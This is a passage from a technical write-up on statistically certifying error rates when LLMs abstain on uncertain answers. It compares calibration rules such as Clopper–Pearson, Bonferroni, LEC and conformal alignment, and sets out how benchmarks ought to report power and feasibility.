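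The problem gets worse with two thresholds. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. If the judge's uncertainty is above one threshold, the system fetches evidence from the web, asks the judge again and applies a second threshold. They prove the guarantee for a fixed pair of thresholds, but then search over all pairs of observed scores at the full $\delta$. They also report a variant that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 distinct scores for each threshold, the divisor is a million, and certifying a 5% error level takes 328 error-free answers instead of 59. The increase is less than sixfold because the required count grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

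The rule printed in *COIN* has the opposite flaw. Wang and colleagues take the largest threshold $t$ for which the bound is at most $\alpha$ at $t$ and at every smaller threshold. As they argue, this removes the need to correct for multiple tests, but the smallest thresholds usually accept too few answers to pass. A threshold that accepts a single answer has a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.95 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Read literally, the rule therefore certifies nothing at any useful error level unless at least 59 answers tie for the lowest score. Such ties are common with discrete semantic entropy but not with the option probabilities that Wang and colleagues used on CommonsenseQA, so a different rule presumably produced their results there. Badshah and colleagues print the same condition for their single-threshold version.

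### Valid ways to choose the threshold

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to list $K$ candidate thresholds before seeing any labels, test each at $\delta/K$, and keep the largest that passes. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the probability that any of them fails is at most $\delta$, however the evaluator chooses among the thresholds that pass. With $K=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the minimum error-free counts rise from 59, 149 and 299 to 149, 377 and 757. With $K=20$ they are 117, 297 and 597. A shorter list requires fewer labels but leaves wider gaps between candidates, and the rule rejects answers whose scores fall between the best candidate and the best possible threshold.

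Where the candidate thresholds are placed affects a comparison of estimators. Dong and Shinnou suggest spacing them evenly over the range of scores or taking quantiles from a pilot sample. Even spacing makes the result depend on the scale of the score, so squaring every score would change an estimator's power although the order of the answers stays the same. Quantiles avoid this, and for scores without ties, the evaluator can even take them from the calibration set itself. If the threshold is the 200th lowest score, then given its value, the 199 answers below it are independent draws from the answers that the threshold would accept, so the exact bound applies to those 199.

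Scores with few possible values don't need quantiles. Ten samples can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so a list of 100 thresholds can include every value that discrete semantic entropy can take. The evaluator should still divide $\delta$ by the same $K$ for every estimator, or the coarser scores get a slightly easier test.

Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full level $\delta$. The evaluator lists the thresholds in advance, from the most cautious to the most permissive, tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. That threshold was fixed in advance, so it passes with probability at most $\delta$. The argument does not require the true error to rise steadily with the threshold.

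The drawback is that the result depends on where the sequence starts. Suppose the most trusted answers have a true error of 1% and the error level is 5%. A sequence that starts at 59 accepted answers needs all 59 to be right, so 45% of the time it stops without certifying anything. If it starts at 311, where the bound allows nine errors, it passes the first test more than 99% of the time, but it can no longer certify a rule that accepts fewer than 311 calibration answers. The starting point has to come from a pilot sample or earlier experience, because adjusting it after seeing the labels would be another form of scanning.

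Both methods are instances of *Learn then Test*. The p-value for each threshold is the probability of $w$ or fewer errors in $m$ answers if the true error rate were $\alpha$. It is at most $\delta$ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most $\alpha$. Any procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection across all the tests can then set the threshold.

A third option is to pick the threshold on one set of labelled questions and test it once, at the full $\delta$, on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a Bonferroni correction on the same data. Its system translates maths answers into statements for the proof checker Lean and accepts an answer if enough of the model's sampled solutions lead to a proved statement. The system's three cutoffs give 125 combinations. With 151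 calibration problems and a 15% error level, using separate sets certified a rule in 12 of 20 random partitions, while the Bonferroni correction certified none.

The difference comes from the minimum number of error-free answers each method needs. Certifying a 15% error level at $\delta/125$ takes at least 49, but Lean proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 of 151. A single check at the full $\delta$ takes 19. With a better translator, which raised coverage to 79%, the corrected search certified a rule in 17 of 20 partitions. The separate split is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce relative to the number of candidates, but in a benchmark with a fixed number of labels, those used to pick the threshold must be taken from the calibration set or the test set.

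### LEC's rule and its theorem

The rule that Wang and colleagues propose in *LEC* uses no confidence bound. Its condition on a threshold, written as a formula, is

$$\frac{w+1}{m}\le\alpha .$$

If no accepted answer is wrong, this requires only 20, 50 or 100 accepted answers at error levels of 5%, 2% and 1%, about a third of what Clopper–Pearson needs at a single threshold. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the theorem limits only the average error over calibration sets. On CommonsenseQA with OpenChat-3.5 and $\alpha=0.05$, the observed error averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits, so it probably exceeded 5% in close to half of them. Someone who calibrates once and deploys the result may want a stronger guarantee.

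The theorem is also false as stated. Wang, Ye and colleagues give a counterexample, and another needs almost no calculation. If the score is again useless and the base error rate $p$ is above $\alpha$, neither the calibration labels nor a new answer's score gives any information about whether that answer is right. An accepted answer is therefore wrong with probability $p$, which exceeds the theorem's bound of $\alpha$.

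The theorem does not hold, because the rule sometimes accepts answers in this situation. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $p=0.10$, the 20 most trusted calibration answers are all correct 12% of the time, and the rule then certifies a threshold. It can also certify one at 40 answers with at most one error, or at 60 with at most two, so overall it certifies a threshold for about one calibration set in six. In each of those cases, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, twice the limit.

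The mistake is in a step borrowed from conformal risk control, a method for keeping an average loss below a limit. An accepted answer has a loss of $-\alpha$ if it is right and $1-\alpha$ if it is wrong, and a rejected answer has a loss of 0. The error rate among accepted answers is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the expected loss is at most zero. LEC's rule keeps the total loss of the $n$ calibration answers at $-1$ or less, and one new answer adds less than 1, so the total over all $n+1$ answers is below zero. Wang and colleagues then set the expected loss of the new answer equal to the expected total divided by $n+1$, as if the new answer were interchangeable with the calibration answers.

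A new accepted answer can have a higher expected loss than the calibration answers' average, because the threshold was fitted to the calibration answers and not to the new one. In the example where all 20 calibration answers are right, each has a loss of $-0.05$, but a new accepted answer has an expected loss of $0.10-0.05=+0.05$.

For some losses there is a way around this. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) divides the standard proof into two steps. The first uses a hypothetical threshold computed with the new answer's loss included. This threshold treats all $n+1$ answers alike, so averaging over them is legitimate and the expected loss stays within the limit. The second step compares it with the actual threshold, which is computed without the new answer but with a safety margin, and is always at least as cautious as the hypothetical one. If more caution never raises the loss, the actual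 threshold also keeps the expected loss within the limit.

In selective answering, however, a more cautious threshold can raise the loss by rejecting right answers. Lin and Dong point out that accepting a right answer and accepting a wrong one move the loss in opposite directions, so the finite-sample theorem does not apply.

### Newer results for losses that can go either way

Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the guarantee holds without monotone losses. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove that with a preset list of $K$ thresholds and $n$ labels, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$. For losses between 0 and 1 and a list of 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 0.056 with 1,000 labels, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. They also show that the excess is of this order for some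 distributions, so no analysis of this selection rule can improve on the rate.

These allowances are too large for strict error levels. Getting the allowance below 0.02 takes about 8,000 labels, and the allowance grows when expected loss is converted to accepted-answer error. If the expected loss exceeds its limit by $\beta$ and the rule accepts a share $\pi$ of all answers, the accepted-answer error can exceed $\alpha$ by $\beta/\pi$. At an acceptance rate of 50%, an allowance of 0.056 becomes about 11 percentage points.

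Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, obtains smaller allowances by measuring how stable the chosen threshold is. Let $S$ be the largest number of places the threshold can move in the ranking when any one answer is removed from the calibration data and the threshold is chosen again. For $\alpha$ below one half, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most $2(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[S]/(n+1)$. When a score ranks answers well, the running error rate crosses $\alpha$ once and does not stay close to it, so $S$ should be small. With $\alpha=0.05$, 1,000 labels and an average $S$ of 5, the allowance would be just under 0.01.

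This allowance must also be divided by the acceptance rate. The corollary that Angelopoulos prints for selective classification omits that step, and a useless score is a counterexample to it. If 35% of answers are wrong and the limit is 25%, the threshold sits at the cautious end of the ranking and barely moves, so the printed formula would put the error among accepted answers close to 25%. But the rule rarely accepts an answer, and 35% of those it accepts are wrong. Restoring the division resolves the contradiction, because the tiny acceptance rate makes the allowance large.

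The result gives a reason to expect LEC's rule to come close to its target on average when the score is good and the calibration set is large, as it did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. But the expected value of $S$ depends on the unknown distribution, and Angelopoulos proposes estimating it by resampling the data. The result is therefore approximate and specific to a particular score. The approximation is least reliable for weak scores, which a benchmark also includes.

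### Conformal alignment

Conformal alignment, the method of Gui and colleagues, tests each new answer separately instead of certifying a threshold in advance. Its null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong. If a new answer has score $U_j$, its p-value is

$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{wrong calibration answers with score at most }U_j\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers looked as trustworthy as the new answer. For a batch of $M$ new answers, the method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/M$ and accepts the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. The original version uses scores from a trained predictor, but any uncertainty score can replace them.

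The method guarantees that the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted is at most $\alpha$, counting a batch with no accepted answers as zero. Because of this convention, when the score is useless and the base error rate is high, the method satisfies the guarantee by rarely accepting any answers, even though those it does accept are wrong at the base rate. The decision on one answer also depends on which other questions are in the batch, so there is no fixed threshold to deploy.

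Wang and colleagues compared *COIN* with conformal alignment for Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA at $\alpha=0.15$, and reported a power of 0.85 for *COIN* and 0.49 for conformal alignment. They attribute the gap to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they say rejects many correct answers. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because conformal alignment used a trained predictor instead of the uncertainty score, and the rule printed for *COIN* cannot have produced the power reported for it. A rule with a fixed threshold is more convenient for ranking estimators, because each estimator's result then depends on its calibration set and not on the composition of the test batch.

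### How much the rule alone changes power

The number of errors that each rule tolerates shows how far apart they are. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers and $\delta=0.05$ where it applies. The largest error counts that still pass are:

| Rule | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.02$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEC | 49 | 19 | 9 |
| Clopper–Pearson, one fixed threshold | 38 | 12 | 4 |
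| Clopper–Pearson, list of 100 thresholds | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| Hoeffding, one fixed threshold | 11 | cannot pass | cannot pass |

The differences between the rules matter more as the error level gets stricter. At 5%, LEC's rule allows less than twice as many errors as the corrected Clopper–Pearson rule, but at 1% it allows nine times as many.

The same effect appears in measured power. Wang and colleagues applied three rules to the same answers, labels and semantic-entropy scores on TriviaQA at $\alpha=0.05$:

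| Model | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | infeasible | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | infeasible | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | infeasible | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the power is 0, 0.39 or 0.49, depending on the rule. The Clopper–Pearson column comes from the uncorrected scan, so a valid version would have somewhat lower power. Dong and Shinnou ran the same scan and also report 0.39 for this model, but their average excludes 4 of 100 splits in which no threshold passed.

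Differences between estimators can be smaller than this. Wang and colleagues report a power of 0.87 for semantic entropy and 0.94 for EigV, using LLaMA-3.1-70B, ten samples and LEC's rule at $\alpha=0.02$. Two equally good estimators could easily show a gap of that size if one's power came from a paper that used LEC's rule and the other's from a paper that used Clopper–Pearson.

The choice of rule can even reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose the 500 answers that estimator A scores as least uncertain contain nine evenly spaced errors, and the 300 that estimator B scores as least uncertain contain none. Beyond those, most answers are wrong for both estimators. At $\alpha=0.02$, LEC's rule accepts 491 right answers for A and 300 for B. Clopper–Pearson still accepts 300 for B but nothing for A, because nine errors in 500 are too many to rule out a true error rate above 2%. Both rankings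 are computed correctly. A gives more right answers if a plausible 2% error rate is enough, but only B can support a certificate.

A benchmark therefore has to fix one rule for all its estimators and report with its results the bound, $\delta$, the number of candidate thresholds and how the evaluator chose them. For comparing numbers of certified answers, a sensible default is the Clopper–Pearson bound with a preset list of $K$ thresholds, each tested at level $\delta/K$. It is valid for any score, however poor, and needs no starting point that might favor one estimator over another.

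## Measuring power at strict error levels

With the calibration rule settled, an evaluator still has to decide how to score what it accepts. Suppose a random split leaves $N$ test answers, $C$ of which are right. The certified threshold accepts $M$ answers, and $W$ of those are wrong. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate}=\frac{M}{N},\qquad \text{accepted-answer error}=\frac{W}{M},\qquad \text{power}=\frac{M-W}{C}.$$

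If calibration certifies no threshold, the system abstains on every question, so the acceptance rate and power are zero and the error rate among accepted answers is undefined. The feasibility rate is the share of random splits in which calibration certifies a threshold.

Many papers report only the acceptance rate. It converts to power if the base error rate $e$ is known:

$$\text{power}=\frac{\text{acceptance rate}\times(1-\text{accepted-answer error})}{1-e}.$$

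The denominator is the model's base accuracy. Published numbers agree with the formula. In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues report acceptance rates of 20.3%, 50.7% and 33.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA at $\alpha=0.05$. Dong and Shinnou report base error rates of 23.9%, 21.2% and 27.1% for the same models and dataset. If about 5% of accepted answers are wrong, the formula gives powers of 0.253, 0.611 and 0.435, compared with published values of 0.255, 0.611 and 0.434. The conversion is exact within one split and approximate for averages over splits.

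An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the base error rate. Lin and Dong report that their rule accepted 46.2% of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and that 14.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. The rule's power is then 0.66 if the model gets 60% of the questions right, and 0.49 if it gets 80% right.

For estimators tested on the same answers, power and acceptance rate usually give the same ranking, because the certified rules end up with similar error rates. The rankings can differ when large groups of answers share the same score, which can leave one rule further below the error level than another. Suppose one rule accepts 700 right and 40 wrong answers out of 1,000, and another accepts 690 right and 60 wrong. The second has the higher acceptance rate (75% against 74%) only because it accepts 20 more wrong answers.

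### A useless score and a perfect one

A random score has a true error of $e$ at every threshold, so its power equals its acceptance rate. If $\alpha$ is below $e$, no threshold is safe, and a valid calibration rule certifies a threshold on at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets, so the average power is at most $\delta$. If $\alpha$ is far enough above $e$ for calibration to certify the whole dataset, the power is 1. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests confidence scores for identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same baseline, in which rejecting answers in arbitrary order leaves the error at the base rate at every acceptance rate.

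A perfect score ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. The rule can accept all the right answers and then keep adding wrong ones until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, so the highest possible acceptance rate is

$$\pi_{\max}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-e}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

At any error level $\alpha$ clearly below the base error rate $e$, power ranges from about 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one, provided the calibration set is large enough. The highest possible acceptance rate, however, depends on both $e$ and $\alpha$. With a base error rate of 20%, for example, it is 84% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 89% at $\alpha=0.10$.

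Actual estimators fall well short of the ceiling. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared a dozen estimators on twelve models that answer questions about images. They measured the largest acceptance rate at which the observed error stays within 20%:

| Answer length | Average accuracy | Best estimator's acceptance rate | Perfect score's acceptance rate | Best estimator's power |
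|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 51% | 78% | 0.66 |
| One sentence | 68.7% | 65% | 86% | 0.76 |
| Long | 55.6% | 36% | 70% | 0.52 |

The values in the last two columns are approximate because they were calculated by applying the formulas above to averages over models. They are also optimistic because Seifi and colleagues chose each threshold on the same labels they used to measure the error, so a certified rule would accept fewer answers.

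### Choosing the error levels

An error level is useful for comparing estimators only if their power can differ at that level. Once $\alpha$ is well above the base error rate, calibration certifies the whole dataset for every estimator. Dong and Shinnou tested five levels on TriviaQA, from 0.05 to 0.25, with models whose base error rates ran from 8.8% to 16.9%. At 0.20 and 0.25, every model had a power of 1.000 with either bound, so the results at those two levels don't help evaluate the uncertainty score.

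The gap between two estimators can also close gradually as $\alpha$ approaches the base rate. In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues give these powers for LLaMA-3.1-70B on TriviaQA with ten samples per question:

| Error level $\alpha$ | Semantic entropy | EigV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.867 | 0.941 | 0.075 |
| 0.03 | 0.949 | 0.980 | 0.031 |
| 0.04 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

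The model gets about 4.75% of answers wrong, judging by the error rate when the rule accepts nearly all of them. A 5% limit is therefore loose enough for the rule to accept nearly every answer with either estimator, so testing only at that level would make the two look equally good.

The size of the calibration set limits how low $\alpha$ can go. With $\delta=0.05$ and a preset list of 100 thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson bound needs at least 149, 377 or 757 accepted answers at error levels of 5%, 2% and 1%, even if none of them is wrong. Dividing by the number of right answers in the calibration set gives the smallest power, other than zero, that an estimator can get. For a base error rate of 20%, it is roughly:

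| Calibration labels | $\alpha=0.05$ | $\alpha=0.02$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The first two rows match TriviaQA experiments by Wang and colleagues, who used about 1,000 calibration questions in *COIN* and about 4,000 in *LEC*. With 1,000 calibration questions and $\alpha=0.01$, an estimator has to rank 757 of the roughly 800 correct answers ahead of the first mistake. An estimator that ranks only 700 ahead of it has zero power, the same as a random score.

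These minimums assume an error-free block, which is rare. If the accepted answers have a true error rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 2,700 accepted calibration answers for an 80% chance of certifying them at $\alpha=0.02$. An evaluator who can't label that many will probably get many zeros at 2%, which are evidence about the size of the calibration set as much as about the estimators.

The test set also has to be large enough. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that the observed error becomes unstable when a rule accepts few answers, and recommends evaluating at moderate acceptance rates. That advice doesn't help someone who needs 2% error from a model that reaches it only at low acceptance rates; they need more test questions. Measuring a true error of 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 accepted test answers.

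It seems best to start with the error levels that users of the system would want, estimate the base error rate on a pilot sample, and check which levels lie between the two limits. If none does, the benchmark needs more labels or harder questions. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports an extreme case on XNLI, a sentence-comparison task in 15 languages. Only two languages reached an observed error of 10% at any threshold, and none reached 5%, so a comparison at 5% would have contained only zeros.

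At least two levels should lie between the limits, because the better estimator at one level can be the worse one at another.

### Why AUROC can pick the wrong estimator

Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and two estimators each sort them into a low-uncertainty group and a high-uncertainty group. Estimator A's low-uncertainty group contains 500 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while estimator B's contains 700 right and 40 wrong.

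Let $T$ be the share of right answers that fall in the low block and $F$ the share of wrong answers that do. AUROC counts a tie as half a success, so with two blocks it equals $(1+T-F)/2$. A has $T=0.625$ and $F=0.025$, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. B has $T=0.875$ and $F=0.20$, which gives 0.84.

At $\alpha=0.05$, A's low block is acceptable, with an error of $5/505=1.0\%$, and A's power is 0.625. B's low block has an error of $40/740=5.4\%$, so B has no acceptable threshold and its power is zero. At $\alpha=0.10$, B's low block is acceptable too, and B's power is 0.875. A's power stays at 0.625 because its only looser threshold accepts every answer, with an error of 20%.

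| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.84 | B |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.068 | 0.075 | A |
| Share of answers in the correct block | 0.695 | 0.860 | B |
| Power at $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.625 | 0 | A |
| Power at $\alpha=0.10$ | 0.625 | 0.875 | B |

With certification, B still overtakes A, but at a different error level. If these are calibration counts and the rule tests 100 thresholds at $\delta/100$ each, it certifies A's low block at any $\alpha$ above about 3.4% and B's above about 8.7%. Only A is usable between these two levels. Above 8.7%, B is better until about 24.5%, where the rule certifies the whole dataset for both.

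The ROC curve shows where the disagreement comes from. It plots $T$ against $F$ for every threshold, and AUROC is the average height of the curve. The accepted-answer error at a threshold is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$T\ \ge\ F\cdot\frac{e\,(1-\alpha)}{(1-e)\,\alpha}.$$

Ignoring calibration, the power at $\alpha$ is the height of the highest point on the curve that is on or above this line. Because $T$ can't exceed 1, only a strip at the left edge of the plot matters. With a base error rate of 20%, the strip extends to $F=0.44$ at $\alpha=0.10$, 0.21 at 0.05, 0.08 at 0.02 and 0.04 at 0.01. AUROC averages over the full width of the plot, so at $\alpha=0.02$ more than nine tenths of that width doesn't affect power.

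AUROC and power can therefore rank two estimators differently only if their curves cross. If one estimator's curve is never below the other's, its power is at least as high at every error level. But an estimator with a high AUROC can still have zero power at a strict error level. Suppose an estimator gives the same lowest score to all 800 right answers and 17 of the 200 wrong ones, and a higher score to the other 183. Its AUROC is 0.96. The 817 answers with the lowest score have an error rate of $17/817=2.1\%$, so the power at $\alpha=0.02$ is zero. This can happen with black-box estimators when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

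Seifi and colleagues found milder disagreements between AUROC and acceptance rate in real data. On long answers, kernel language entropy, which is computed from a graph of the similarities among ten samples, had the best AUROC (0.74, against 0.73 for the runner-up). But P(true), the probability a model gives to the statement that its own answer is true, had the highest acceptance rate at 20% error, 36%, against 33% for kernel language entropy. This three-point gap may be noise, because the two long-answer sets have only 278 items between them. The result on sentence-length answers is harder to dismiss as noise. Letting the model reply "UNKNOWN" gave an AUROC of 0.67 and an acceptance rate of 34%, while semantic entropy with ten samples had a lower AUROC, 0.64, but accepted 44%. The "UNKNOWN" score has only two values, so a rule that accepts some answers but not all has only one possible threshold,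 and for some models the error rate at that threshold was presumably above 20%.

### Other summary measures

In the example above, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) happens to agree with power at 5%, but it doesn't show that B is better at 10%. Excess AURC subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. For a single model, that area is the same for every estimator (0.021 in the example), so the order doesn't change. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that even excess AURC depends on the model's accuracy, which is a problem when comparing different models. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC comparisons are fair only when the underlying model is the same.

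*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues for judging risk control at specific operating points, which is the right aim here. But its measure, target calibration error, is the average distance between the test error and the target $\alpha$, so it penalizes an error below the target as much as one equally far above it. At $\alpha=0.05$, estimator A has an error of 1.0%, which is 4 points below the target. Accepting 20 more wrong answers would improve its score by nearly closing that gap.

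Some evaluators first convert the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the answers, so it has no effect on power. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores into ties. As *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out, this leaves fewer acceptance rates to choose from, which can lower power. Isotonic regression also learns the ties from labels, so fitting it on the calibration set would undermine the certificate. Using the raw scores is simplest.

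### How scoring conventions change the results

*COIN* and *LEC* both define power as the share of correct answers accepted, but they apply the definition differently. *COIN* records a power of zero for any split in which the test error exceeds $\alpha$, so a safe threshold can be penalised because of chance variation in the test set. For example, a threshold with a true error of 4.5% is safe at $\alpha=0.05$, but its test error will exceed 5% in about a fifth of test sets with 1,000 accepted answers. This most penalises rules with error close to the limit, which accept the most answers.

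The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at $\alpha=0.25$, Dong and Shinnou report test errors of 23.7% with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 22.7% with Hoeffding's, both with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about 10% of splits exceed 25% with Clopper–Pearson and about 1% with Hoeffding's. *LEC*, which has no such penalty, gives powers of 0.79 and 0.76 for the same model, dataset and level. Setting power to zero on the splits that exceed 25% changes these to 0.72 and 0.76, so Hoeffding's looser bound ranks higher.

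This penalty probably explains part of the odd result in *COIN*, where Hoeffding's bound beats Clopper–Pearson by 0.92 to 0.79. It can't explain all of it, because it only lowers power and so can't turn the 0.76 in *LEC* into 0.92. The experiments must also differ in some other way. The penalty fits better for Qwen2.5-14B at $\alpha=0.15$, where *LEC* reports 0.96 for Clopper–Pearson and *COIN* reports 0.85. Counting 10% of splits as zero would lower the *LEC* figure to 0.86.

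Dong and Shinnou instead average power over the feasible splits only. On TriviaQA at $\alpha=0.05$ with Clopper–Pearson, they report 0.238 for Qwen2.5-3B, with 34 failures in 100 splits, and 0.299 for Vicuna-7B, with 99 failures. Vicuna's higher figure comes from only one split. Counting failures as zero gives 0.157 for Qwen and 0.003 for Vicuna.

*LEC* seems to average in the same way without listing the failures, since its figures are nearly identical to Dong and Shinnou's for the same models. Its power of 0.53 for LLaMA-3.1-8B with Hoeffding's bound matches their 0.534, which leaves out 52 failed splits. Counting those splits as zero power would lower the average to 0.26. *LEC* also reports a power of 0.52 for Vicuna-13B with Hoeffding's bound at $\alpha=0.05$, where Dong and Shinnou could not certify a threshold in any of 100 splits. That figure is probably an average over only a few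 of the 500 splits in *LEC*.

Leaving out the splits where calibration fails also biases the results toward lucky splits. Near the lowest error rate that calibration can certify, the splits that yield a threshold are those whose calibration half happened to contain few highly ranked errors. An estimator that certifies a threshold on only one split in a hundred is of little use to someone who will calibrate once.

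The average error among accepted answers, by contrast, should exclude splits where the rule accepts nothing. The formula in *LEC* sets the observed error to zero for those splits, and including the zeros can hide an error rate above the target. For example, adding 86 zeros to Dong and Shinnou's 14 feasible splits for Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at $\alpha=0.05$ would cut the average error from 5.5% to 0.8%.

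Dong and Shinnou define power as the share of all test answers accepted, but their figures seem to be the share of correct answers accepted. With Clopper–Pearson at $\alpha=0.10$, their TriviaQA figures are within 0.005 of those in *LEC* for all seven models. For Qwen2.5-3B, they report 0.517 and *LEC* reports 0.522. If 0.517 were the share of all answers accepted, the conversion formula would give a power of 0.565.

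A result on CommonsenseQA also suggests that the reported acceptance rates are actually power, the share of right answers accepted. For LLaMA-3.1-8B at $\alpha=0.25$, the reported figure is 0.955, the error rate among accepted answers is 23.8% and the base error rate is 27.1%. If the rule accepted 95.5% of all answers, 97% of the rejected answers would have to be wrong, which is implausible for an uncertainty score on five-option questions. If it accepted 95.5% of the right answers, 62% of the rejected answers would be wrong. The range reported for TriviaQA at $\alpha=0.10$, 52% to 99.9%, is therefore probably also a range of power, in which case the acceptance rates would run from about 47% to 99.9%.

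### What to report at each error level

These discrepancies took some detective work to find because each paper leaves out a number that would have settled the matter. For every estimator and every $\alpha$, a benchmark should give:

- the power averaged over all splits, with infeasible splits counted as zero, as the main result
- the feasibility rate, with the number of splits
- the acceptance rate, averaged in the same way
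- the accepted-answer error over the feasible splits, and the share of those splits in which it exceeds $\alpha$

A comparison should report the base error rate and the numbers of calibration and test questions once per model and dataset. It can include AUROC to describe the score, but not to decide the ranking. Low power with a high feasibility rate means the rule reliably accepts a small share of the right answers, while the same power with a low feasibility rate means it usually accepts nothing and occasionally accepts a lot.

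Three of Dong and Shinnou's results on TriviaQA, at $\alpha=0.05$ with the Clopper–Pearson bound, look like this when their figures are read as the share of right answers accepted:

| Model | Base error | Feasibility rate | Power, feasible splits only | Power, all splits | Acceptance rate, all splits | Accepted-answer error, feasible splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96% | 0.390 | 0.374 | 34.0% | 3.7% |
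| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66% | 0.238 | 0.157 | 13.7% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1% | 0.299 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 5.7% |

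## Choosing the number of samples and the sampling temperature

Every sampling-based score depends on $k$, the number of extra answers per question, and on the temperature at which the model generates them. Many papers take both settings from earlier work, usually ten samples at temperature 1. This does little harm when the permitted error rate is high, but when it is low, whether the calibrated rule can accept any answers may depend on these settings, because they determine which answers tie for the lowest score.

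### The all-agree block

If a score counts agreement, the answers on which all $k$ samples agree tie for the lowest uncertainty score. If more than a share $\alpha$ of these answers are wrong, as in the experiments of Arana and colleagues at a 5% limit, even the lowest threshold exceeds the error limit. Higher thresholds almost always exceed it too, because they also accept answers with some disagreement, which are wrong more often. The score then has zero power, however many questions the evaluator labels.

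Taking more samples gives the score more possible values. Semantic entropy depends only on the cluster sizes, so it can take at most 7, 42, 176 and 627 values for $k=5$, 10, 15 and 20. Most of the additional values belong to widely scattered answers, which a strict rule rejects. The useful additional values are close to zero. The smallest possible disagreement gives an entropy of 0.50 with five samples and 0.20 with twenty, and with twenty the rule can distinguish splits of 20–0, 19–1 and 18–2.

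More samples also change which answers are in the unanimous block. An answer that the model gives with probability $p$ on each draw is unanimous with probability $p^k$:

| Chance of the answer on each draw | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, there is a one-in-three chance that five samples will all give that answer, and almost no chance that twenty will. A wrong answer that the model always gives stays unanimous at any $k$. Taking more samples also makes some right answers lose unanimity, sometimes only because the entailment model classifies a paraphrase as a different answer. If that happens to 1% of samples, about 18% of perfectly consistent answers will no longer count as unanimous at $k=20$.

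### How power changes with the sample count

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gives each right answer on 98% of draws. Of the 200 wrong answers, it repeats 10 on every draw and 100 on 80% of draws, and the other 90 vary so much that no sensible threshold accepts them. The score is the share of samples that disagree with the displayed answer. Ignoring the margin that calibration needs, the expected results are:

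| $k$ | Error in the unanimous block | Power at $\alpha=0.05$ | Power at $\alpha=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.05% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.7% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

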